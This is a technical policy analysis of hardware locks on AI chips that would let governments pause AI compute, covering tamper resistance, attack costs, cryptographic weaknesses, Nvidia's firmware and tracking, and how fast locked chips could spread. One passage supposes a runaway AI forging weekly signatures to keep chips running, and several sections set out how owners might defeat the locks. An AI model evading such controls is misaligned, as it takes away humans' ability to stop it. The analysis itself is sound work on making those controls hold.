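No chip is known to be truly tamper-proof, meaning that nobody could alter it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines two more realistic standards. Interference with a tamper-evident device leaves traces that an inspector can find afterwards, such as a broken seal. A tamper-responding device detects interference and reacts automatically, for example by erasing its keys or permanently disabling itself.

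### The cost of unlocking ten thousand chips

An owner who wants to escape a pause needs thousands of working chips, as Petrie and Aarne point out, while a thief who wants to copy an AI model may need to break into only one device. This gives the defender an advantage, because a lock that a skilled team can defeat can still be useful if the team has to start again with each chip.

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips. Ten thousand is about 0.05 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. Buterin's pause would deliberately leave the equivalent of 200,000 to 2 million running. But 10,000 chips in one building can do much more than 10,000 scattered around the world. DeepSeek trained its v3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. With 10,000 of them, the run would take about 12 days if the work scaled evenly.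 DeepSeek v3 is far behind today's best models, but training methods have improved since.

The attacker's costs can be written as

cost per unlocked chip = *F* ÷ *n* + *a* ÷ *s*

Here *F* is the cost of developing the method, *n* is the number of chips unlocked, *a* is the cost of each attempt (including the chip), and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a covert group spends $200 million developing a physical attack, each attempt costs $40,000, and half of them ruin the chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would then cost $100,000 each, using up the whole $1 billion. Unlocking a million would still cost about $80,000 each.

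Each attempt to exploit a software flaw costs almost nothing and nearly always succeeds. The same $200 million would come to $20,000 a chip if spread over 10,000 chips, but only $200 a chip over a million. A mistake in the lock's code could therefore do far more damage than a laboratory attack that works on one chip.

Physical attacks also take time, and a pause would last only a year or two. If a workstation could process one chip a day and half the attempts succeeded, unlocking 10,000 chips in a year would take 55 workstations, and unlocking a million would take about 5,500.

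Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That seems reasonable in ordinary times, when an owner needs only a weekly download to comply with the lock. In a pause, however, complying would mean losing nearly all of its AI computing, and an unlocked chip would be worth far more than usual because most others would be off. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious than Ansari, and think that states can probably break the best current enclosures and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether a determined state would end up with a few hundred working chips or a few hundred thousand.

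### A sealed enclosure or scattered blocks

The flexHEG designs put the accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a guarded processor that enforces the rules. A mesh of fine conductors can run through the walls, and a circuit can detect a cut by measuring the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors can detect abnormal temperatures, radiation or voltages.

AI chips are difficult to enclose securely. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the enclosure without leaving an opening for an attacker. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that the fast connections between chips also have to pass through the enclosure.

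An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but technicians couldn't repair anything inside without opening it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions, so at most 363 were due to hardware. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about one hardware interruption a month. Some of these faults might need only a restart, and the rack could contain spare chips. But an attacker who opened one rack would get access to all 72 chips.

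Petrie and colleagues expect that a very high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve. They suggest that early versions might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras.

With Petrie's scattered blocks, the attacker has to defeat thousands of small locks instead of one processor. The reliability needed is extraordinary. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damage 99.9 percent of the time, and a single failure ruins the chip. The chance of getting through 10,000 blocks is

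0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one chip in 22,000. If the attacker improves to 99.99 percent, however, more than a third of the chips survive. The attacker's real task would also be somewhat easier, because a chip may still be useful with a few damaged parts.

To make physical attacks harder, Petrie would place the lock's transistors beside the chip's essential ones, so that trying to edit the lock risks damaging the essential transistors. The blocks could also run their checks at different times and include detectors for electrical interference. Auditors would examine the chip's layout to make sure no useful computation could bypass the blocks.

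Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers added protections like those in smartcards and payment terminals. Even if each block tripled in size, 10,000 of them would take up only 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors. Some of the protections Ansari lists are meant to keep secrets from leaking, and the main version of the block has no secret to leak because it contains only a public key. The doubt is more serious for the versions that store a secret, and for the detectors that every version would need.

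Thousands of blocks give little protection against a mistake they all share, because an attacker who finds it in one can use it against every block. The same applies to a backdoor added during design or manufacture. Ansari considers backdoors a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks, since one backdoor could affect a whole production run. An enclosure also gives little protection if the backdoor is in the processor inside it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design, scanning random samples, and taking a majority vote among three processors from different manufacturers.

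The two approaches can be combined, and Petrie lists enclosures among the defences for chips with scattered blocks.

### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

In April 2026, Ansari argued that the right standard is tamper evidence backed by inspection, rather than tamper-proofing. This follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material but can't physically stop the diversion. For AI chips, defeating the lock would have to cost companies and covert groups more than complying with it. A state might still defeat the lock, but would leave evidence for inspectors to find.

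Tamper-evident enclosures are simpler to build, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. Inspection also works best against large-scale tampering. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its owner has altered 10,000. Inspectors who examine 30 chips at random have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, if they always recognize the signs of tampering. If the owner has altered only 100, the inspectors need to examine about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance, but 100 altered chips matter much less.

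The owner might hide altered chips and report them as lost, so inspectors would have to treat missing chips as suspicious. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs, but they think it would be hard to do this unnoticed across much of a data centre, especially one that also has cameras.

This standard suits the years before a pause, when an owner might secretly prepare chips for later use. Inspectors could find those chips while governments still had time to respond. During a pause, a state might openly break the agreement and turn the inspectors away, so a broken seal would make no difference. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that tamper evidence is enough to verify how chips have been used, but that guaranteeing their future use, as a pause must, also requires a tamper response.

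They also argue that a system doesn't have to be perfect if it makes cheating costly enough, and give the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining.

A chip that detected tampering could disable itself by sending a damaging voltage through its own circuits or by permanently changing thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne also mention a reactive material that would burn the chip's surface. But a false alarm would destroy an honest owner's property. If one chip in 10,000 had a false alarm each year, about 2,000 frontier chips would be lost annually. The sensors also need a battery to work when the chip is unplugged, and designers would have to decide whether a flat battery should disable the chip or leave it unguarded. Petrie and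 colleagues would keep the detection system separate from the guarded processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

Scattered blocks avoid some of these problems because they resist tampering without destroying anything and still work after inspectors leave. For Buterin's purpose, scattered blocks with ordinary seals and inspections look more promising than a self-destructing enclosure, if engineers can build the blocks without a shared flaw.

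### If somebody breaks the cryptography

None of these physical defences would help if an attacker could forge the signatures. Anyone who found a quick way to derive the signers' private keys from the public ones could sign for every week of the pause. With a global signature, the forger could post the forged signatures online for every chip owner to use.

On an ordinary computer, an update can replace a broken cryptographic algorithm. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls the ability to replace algorithms without losing security or interrupting operations "crypto agility", and applies the term to both hardware and software. A lock with its keys and algorithm fixed in silicon lacks this ability, so the chip must rely on them for its whole life.

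On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the discoveries didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

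The companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased AI models. A runaway AI, the threat Buterin has in mind, might find such a weakness by itself and forge signatures without anyone touching a chip.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has revealed whether the discovery only weakens the assumptions behind the algorithms or breaks them completely. Outsiders suspect that it affects elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who thinks 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume the problem covers both RSA and elliptic curves. If they are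 right, the main version of Petrie's block has a serious problem, because it uses an elliptic-curve signature.

A designer could switch to ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. However, Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic has published research weakening the mathematics behind it. The method doesn't break ML-DSA in practice, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Otto also reports that the US National Security Agency advises identifying equipment that can't receive updates and deciding what to deal with first. Millions of AI chips with fixed locks would greatly increase the amount of such equipment.

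Petrie's mixture of different blocks on each chip is meant for this situation. Some of the blocks would use algorithms that resist quantum computers. If half of a chip's 10,000 blocks used elliptic curves and somebody broke those, the other 5,000 would still stop the chip. The mixture also makes the chip less reliable, because a fault in any one kind of block could stop it during normal use. But since the December announcement, a permanent lock that relied on a single algorithm would be hard to justify.

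Buterin's scheme can't easily use the blocks that share a secret with the authorizer. For one signature to work on every chip, all the chips would need the same secret, and an attacker who extracted it from one chip could unlock them all.

A hash chain, an old method for one-time passwords, would avoid this problem, although neither Buterin nor Petrie proposes it. A signer picks a secret random number and hashes it 1,040 times, once for each week in 20 years. The factory stores the final result in every chip. In week 1 the signer publishes the result just before the final one, in week 2 the one before that, and so on. In week *n*, the chip hashes the published value *n* times and checks that the answer matches the stored one. Nobody can calculate next week's value from this week's without reversing the hash. The chip contains no secret and needs no public-key mathematics such as elliptic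 curves, but it needs a protected clock to know which week it is.

The three signers could also use three different algorithms. If the chips required all three signatures, a forger would have to break all three algorithms to run them without any signer's help. Breaking just one would still remove that signer's veto, because the other two could keep the chips running through a pause by signing as usual and adding a forged third signature.

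## What today's chips can do and whether they can be converted

Manufacturers already build parts of a heartbeat licence into AI chips, because they want to keep malicious code off the chips and protect customers' data. Buterin's scheme needs six things from a chip. They include rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware that is genuine but has no lock, and a gate, which holds back the chip's essential logic until a valid signature arrives. Nvidia's H100 and the newer Blackwell chips have some of the six:

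| What the design needs | What the H100 and Blackwell chips have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | A dedicated security processor | Protection from an owner with a laboratory |
| Signed firmware | Yes | A signing key that no single company controls |
| Rollback protection | Yes, at least on one version of the H100 | Confirmation for every board |
| Secure memory that survives power loss | Fuses and a stored version number | A known amount of free space |
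| Trusted clock or counter | Counters of work done | Protection from the owner, and a calendar clock |
| Gate on essential logic | A check at start-up | A gate that closes again when permission lapses |

### How an Nvidia chip starts

According to Nvidia, its data-centre chips have authenticated their firmware since the V100. The next two generations added a way to revoke old firmware and defences against fault injection, in which attackers disturb a chip to cause an error they can exploit. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, added a root of trust on the chip.

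Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes what happens when a Hopper or Blackwell chip powers on:

1. A small security processor starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The driver, a program on the server that operates the chip, sends the security processor the location of the next piece of firmware and its signature.
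3. The security processor checks the signature and starts the firmware only if it is valid.
4. That firmware checks and loads a larger program, which manages the chip from then on.

These chips already won't start without a valid signature, but that signature authenticates the firmware and doesn't expire after a week. A heartbeat licence would need a second signature that does. The chip would also have to check for it while running, because an operator can leave a chip switched on for months.

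A lock in the firmware would at least stay in place from loading until the next reset, because the hardware blocks any change to the firmware in that period (Nertney and Mandakolathur 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

The signature in step 3 uses RSA with a key of about 3,000 bits. RSA is one of the methods that came under suspicion after Anthropic and OpenAI announced their discoveries in December 2026. Nobody has said publicly that keys of this size are unsafe. But if somebody could forge these signatures, an owner could load firmware without the lock, however strong the weekly signature's cryptography was.

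The evidence for rollback protection is a product brief, quoted by Petrie, for one version of the H100. According to the brief, a separate security chip on the circuit board provides the protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's chips, lists this component first in the start-up sequence "if present", so some boards may not have it. The study also couldn't establish the exact order of one later step, because it happens inside the chip, where it couldn't be observed. Rival governments would probably want to see the whole sequence before relying on a lock built into it.

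### Memory, clocks and gates

A chip with rollback protection has to permanently store the lowest firmware version it may run, so it must have some secure memory. Petrie could not tell how much of that memory was free.

Nvidia can also blow fuses in chips that customers already have. On some Hopper chips, a diagnostic program can do this to switch off a faulty memory channel permanently, so that the chip can work again. According to an Nvidia advisory, the repair changed the measurements in the chip's attestation, a signed report on its hardware and software. With some driver versions, repaired chips then failed the attestation check. If a weekly licence had depended on attestation, honest owners would have lost the use of working chips after a repair.

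The H100 has counters that could serve as a meter, tracking operations, instructions, memory accesses, data transfers and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but also the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. A protected clock is the best way to make a global signature work, but the counters don't track the date and these chips have no known battery-backed calendar clock.

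The feature of today's chips that comes closest to a signature requirement is confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data so that the cloud company running the chip can't read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the chip releases the keys for a session only after its attestation passes. But the owner can switch the mode off and use the chip normally, whereas a lock would have to be a setting that the owner can't change. The Linux kernel documentation lists the mode among the chip's "knobs", which are settings that software can change without a firmware update.

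Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 also has a government security rating of Level 2 under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the four-level American standard. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, but not that the device react to it.

### Chips from other companies

Chips from Nvidia's competitors have similar features. CNAS wrote in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple and Intel had many of the functions it wanted, though it was not referring only to AI accelerators. It also said that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Huawei's Ascend accelerators have a root key in fuses, according to *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for confidential computing on those chips. When an Ascend chip starts, its control processor checks that Huawei has signed the firmware. In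 the *Ascend-CC* design, this processor also intercepts every command from the server, so it would be a natural place for a gate.

These features protect a chip from everyone except the company that signs its firmware. Google and Amazon design AI chips largely for their own data centres, so a company that a pause is meant to stop would also sign the firmware, and could write itself a version without the lock. A government could order Huawei or Nvidia to write one for its military. The chips would therefore have to require a second signature on new firmware, from somebody outside the company and preferably outside the country.

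### Petrie's firmware design of 2024

Petrie's 2024 paper works out what a manufacturer could do with these parts and no new hardware. The result is a minimal version of offline licensing that could reach existing chips as a firmware update. After its normal start-up, a modified chip would do the following:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any licence it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
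2. If there is no such licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If there is one, it permanently records the number and adds the licence's clock cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

A programmer could turn this into Buterin's scheme by deleting the check for the chip's name, using the week number as the licence number, and requiring three signatures. Petrie already suggests that several regulators might sign each licence, to guard against a stolen key. But the converted chip would have a stored counter and no protected clock, so an owner could keep it in a warehouse and feed it old signatures during a pause.

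Spare fuses are the safest place to record used licences. If a chip has too few, Petrie suggests making each licence last longer. That is reasonable for export controls, but it would delay a pause. A chip with 50 spare fuses would need licences lasting more than five weeks to get through five years, so a pause could take more than five weeks to begin.

The paper lists verified firmware, rollback protection and secure memory as requirements, and concludes from the H100's product brief that the chip has all three. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. These estimates are rough because the chips' internal details are not public. Petrie compared the task with the limit Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which was probably harder to write because the chip had to recognize one kind of work.

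Petrie did not present the firmware version as fully secure. An attacker might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's readings or disable the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie expected physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. An owner might also find a way to run the chip without the allowance check, possibly using only software, which other owners could copy.

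The year that Petrie estimated for such firmware ended in 2025, and Nvidia had not released any. In December 2025 the company assured customers that its new tracking software contained no "kill switch", as Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*. The estimate could still be right, because no manufacturer is known to have started the work.

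### Chips that never get the update

A manufacturer can write new firmware, but the owner has to install it. Nvidia bundles some of its firmware with its drivers, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes, so a lock could arrive with an ordinary driver update. An owner could avoid the lock by keeping the old driver and disconnecting the chips from the internet.

Rollback protection would not prevent a chip from staying on older firmware that lacks the lock. Suppose version 20 of the firmware introduces the lock. A chip that installs version 20 and raises its stored minimum version to 20 can't return to version 19, but a chip that stays on version 19 never raises its minimum and can run that version until the hardware wears out.

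Owners can also refuse updates after the lock is in place. If version 20 has a flaw that lets owners get around the lock, and version 21 fixes it, an owner can stay on version 20 and keep using the flaw. Petrie therefore recommends testing every release thoroughly before it goes out, since the manufacturer can't fix a bad release on a chip that never updates again. Petrie also recommends paying outside researchers to find flaws.

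Petrie suggests three ways to make owners install the update. A government could require it by law, make it a condition of easy approval for future chip exports, or let the manufacturer withdraw the warranty from chips without it. A cloud company that buys new chips every year would probably install the update under any of these measures. An owner of smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and no export approval to protect. A military can ignore all three measures if its government lets it.

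Regulators would also need proof that owners had complied. A chip could sign a report giving its firmware version and stored minimum, although Petrie was not sure that current reports included the minimum. In 2025 the TEE.fail researchers forged evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode, so an owner might be able to forge evidence of an update too. A regulator would notice a missing report only if it knew the chip existed, and Epoch AI could not name a corporate owner for 4.5 million of the world's frontier chips.

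Another approach is to add hardware to the servers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The old chip would still work without flexHEG's secure processor, so a technician could unlock it by moving it to an ordinary server. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip when somebody opened it. Installers would also have to visit every data centre, and the owners would have to let them in.

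### How long the missing parts would take

CNAS estimated that leading firms could build its proposed design with 18 months to four years of technical work. It thought they could add the missing functions with "moderate development effort", and expected most of the difficulty to lie in protecting those functions from tampering. It proposed starting with a licence in firmware, followed by tamper-evident devices for places that inspectors could visit, and later by chips secure enough to make visits less necessary.

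Petrie's six months is an estimate for a lock that a skilled owner might defeat. CNAS's estimate is compatible with it, because most of CNAS's time would go into making the lock hard to defeat. Neither estimate includes the years that new chips take to replace old ones.

CNAS's range counts from when a company starts work. If work had started when the report was published, the range would run from July 2025 to January 2028, but in April 2026 Ansari still knew of no working prototype of an off-switch.

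Ansari adapted the ratings from technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from a basic idea to a proven system. Off-switches are rated "requires R&D", which corresponds to levels 2 and 3. Control by several parties is rated "speculative", which corresponds to level 1 and covers concepts with no clear path to a working system. Ansari based the ratings on published work, took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and did not test any chips. The survey is out of date on at least one point, because it describes Nvidia's confidential computing as limited to one chip at a time, when the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur had already listed modes for several chips together.

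Ansari's "speculative" rating also covers proposals other than Buterin's, most of which would have several parties approve each large training run. Ansari asks how the parties would manage their keys, who would choose them, what would happen if one did not respond, and how much they would delay the start of a run. Delay is not an issue for Buterin's weekly broadcast, which authorizes the chips whatever they are running. Separate organizations in the drand network have also signed together on schedule for years. But no chip yet requires signatures from such a group, and Buterin has not said who would choose its members.

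### Location checks

The commercial product closest to a governed chip is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025. It began as optional software for customers to monitor their chips. It uses the chips' confidential computing features to indicate which country they are in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records feed into audits by the US Commerce Department. The software is free and currently monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet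 Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about 0.5 percent of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Weeks before Nvidia's announcement, the industry was still disputing whether compulsory checks were possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill and has designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives privately disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,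 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this".

Foster said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so the story depends on the memory of a politician who wants the bill to pass. It is still believable, because the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location checks in software are "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on the H100. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence also makes the private remark more plausible.

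A location check works quite differently from a weekly licence, so none of this means that Nvidia could easily add such a licence. In the method Ansari describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the challenge and reply together have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

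A location check only produces a record. If the chip is in the wrong country, or its owner blocks the challenge, the chip keeps running and an official has to decide what to do. Under a heartbeat licence, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving signatures. A location check also has to identify each chip, whereas Buterin's signature is the same for all chips and doesn't depend on where they are. The two systems could share a root of trust and signed firmware, but Nvidia would still have to build the mechanism that stops the chip.

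A law could combine location tracking with a way to stop chips from running. Ansari mentions "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it can't prove where it is. Foster originally wanted rules both for tracking chips and for keeping unlicensed ones from starting up, as Reuters reported in May 2025. Foster's talk that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), proposed licences with a time limit. According to Newsroom America, Foster now plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If that were the only check, a chip that was already connected could keep running through a pause. A time limit on the licence would prevent this if the chip itself enforced it.

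## Getting the lock into enough chips

A pause affects only the chips that have the lock. Coverage is the share of the world's AI compute that would stop if the signatures stopped. It must be at least 90 percent to achieve Buterin's 90 percent cut.

Governments could get there without changing any existing chip, because new chips are arriving so fast that they soon outweigh the old ones. Suppose that every chip made after a certain day has the lock, and every older chip keeps running without it. If the world's total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

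unlocked share = 1 ÷ *g*ᵗ

The unlocked share falls to a tenth when *t* = log 10 ÷ log *g*. If compute doubles every year, that takes about 3.3 years. A 99 percent cut takes twice as long, about 6.6 years, because the share has to shrink tenfold again.

### How fast compute is growing

Doubling each year is somewhat slower than recent growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate as added capacity if that growth stays steady. At 2.5 times a year, a 90 percent cut becomes possible after 2.5 years and a 99 percent cut after five.

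The total grew faster than that in 2025, when it tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Growth may be slower from here. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to rise from the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1 times a year. At that rate, the 90 percent cut would take 3.1 years.

These figures depend heavily on chip sales continuing to grow. If total compute had been growing 2.5 times a year and chip sales then stayed constant, it would take almost ten years to reach 90 percent coverage. A slump in AI investment would therefore delay the ability to impose a pause, although it would presumably also slow AI development.

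The calculation ignores chips that wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also leaves them out, on the grounds that hardware generally lasts several years and the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total. Retirements would matter more for a 99 percent cut, because the youngest unlocked chip would be at least five years old by then. But owners who expected a pause might keep old chips running longer, because those chips would still work during it.

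None of this can begin until the lock has been developed. CNAS estimates that development will take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites the same researchers' estimate that the mechanisms would then take another four years to spread widely. That fits the calculated coverage after four years, which is 94 percent if compute doubles annually and 97 percent if it grows 2.5 times a year. At the faster growth rate, chip makers who started work in December 2026 would reach 90 percent coverage between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2033. In January 2025, Buterin was planning for a world where strong AI might be five years away, around the start of 2030.

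### What a 90 percent cut would leave running

If only new chips have the lock, a pause would leave running every working chip made before the lock. Even a 90 percent cut in compute would only return the world to the amount it had when locked chips began to ship.

The starting date therefore matters more than it would seem from the percentages. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about fourfold during 18 months of development and 39-fold over four years. A 90 percent cut at the end of 2030 might then leave about four times as much compute as the world has now, and today's compute is enough to train and run today's best models. The cut could still decide a fight with an AI system that needed far more compute than that, but it wouldn't stop AI research.

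If firmware updates added the lock to half of the old compute, half as much would be left running in a pause, and the 90 percent cut would come about nine months sooner.

Buyers might also rush to order unlocked chips before the rule took effect. If they increased the unlocked stock by 50 percent, the 90 percent cut would come about five months later and leave 50 percent more compute running. At present, they would struggle to find that many chips. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

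### Counting chips and counting compute

Counting chips can be a very misleading way to measure coverage. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would have less than 4 percent of the computing power, because Nvidia's chips are on average much more powerful.

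Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

The 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from Epoch appear to be H100-equivalents too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The figure is also out of date, since Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is larger.

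Koopmanschap and Barten put China's share of the 20.2 million at 1.12 million, or 5.5 percent. This counts compute that Chinese companies own, wherever it is, and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from trade and production data that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI services to estimate China's compute at between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is a minimum that assumes 55 percent utilization for chips answering users' requests and 80 percent for chips training models. The higher figure assumes only 20 percent utilization across the whole fleet, to allow for chips in reserve, in transit, between runs or not yet fully online.

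H100-equivalents are a rough measure because they ignore memory and the connections between chips, which both matter a lot for running AI agents. Using an index that includes them, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary compute grew 2.6 times. If that continued, unlocked chips would hold less than a tenth of this capacity after a year and a half. This index may be the better measure for a runaway AI that is already trained and just needs chips to run on.

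### Chips made outside the scheme

So far the arithmetic has assumed that every new chip has the lock. If a share *u* of new compute comes from factories outside the scheme, the unlocked share becomes

*u* + (1 − *u*) ÷ *g*ᵗ

The second part shrinks towards zero but the first never does, so a 90 percent cut is impossible if *u* is 10 percent or more, and a 99 percent cut is impossible if *u* is 1 percent or more. The table shows how many years each cut takes.

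| New compute without the lock | 90 percent cut, compute doubling yearly | 90 percent cut, growing 2.5 times | 99 percent cut, compute doubling yearly | 99 percent cut, growing 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 percent | 3.4 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 2.5 percent | 3.7 | 2.8 | Never | Never |
| 5 percent | 4.2 | 3.2 | Never | Never |
| 8 percent | 5.5 | 4.2 | Never | Never |
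| 10 percent | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Huawei is the obvious candidate to stay outside the scheme, and it is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60 percent. If Nvidia's share of new chips is similar, Huawei makes 2 to 3 percent of the total. Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, are also increasing production of their own chips. A scheme without China could probably reach 90 percent coverage, but is unlikely to reach 99 percent.

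Losing Google would do more damage. Its own TPU chips account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, and those TPUs are about a fifth of the world total in that count. If Google kept making a fifth of new compute without the lock, even the 90 percent cut would be impossible.

China's share could grow. Huawei has been short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Nvidia stayed at its projected 2028 output and kept a 60 percent share, that would be roughly 7 to 11 percent of the world's new compute, close to the limit for a 90 percent cut. But Nvidia's output will probably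 grow between 2028 and 2030, so Huawei's share would probably be lower.

Factories outside the scheme could also keep making chips during a pause. Suppose the world had 500 million H100-equivalents when the pause began, with 50 million of them unlocked. The pause would at first cut usable compute by 90 percent. If Huawei then made 15 million unlocked H100-equivalents a year, the unlocked total would reach 80 million after two years, and the cut would shrink to 84 percent of the original compute.

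### Where a mandate could take hold

Somebody has to make the manufacturers install the lock. Few companies can make frontier AI chips, and each depends on the others, so a government has several places to apply pressure:

| Stage | Main companies | Governments with most control | What they could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Put the lock in every design |
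| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC | Taiwan | Refuse designs without the lock |
| Packaging the processor with its memory | TSMC | Taiwan | Refuse to assemble unlocked chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Sell only to makers of locked chips |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Sell only to factories in the scheme |
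| Export | All of the above | Each exporting country | Make the lock a condition of the licence |

Only the designer can put the lock in. The other companies can refuse to supply a designer who leaves it out, and TSMC is especially well placed to check, because it needs the full circuit layout to make the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and that no current alternative matches its packaging in scale or quality. Taiwan could therefore block nearly all unlocked frontier chips by itself, if TSMC obeyed. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend tracking every chip from the factory to the data centre and halting production at any factory whose chips can't be tracked this way.

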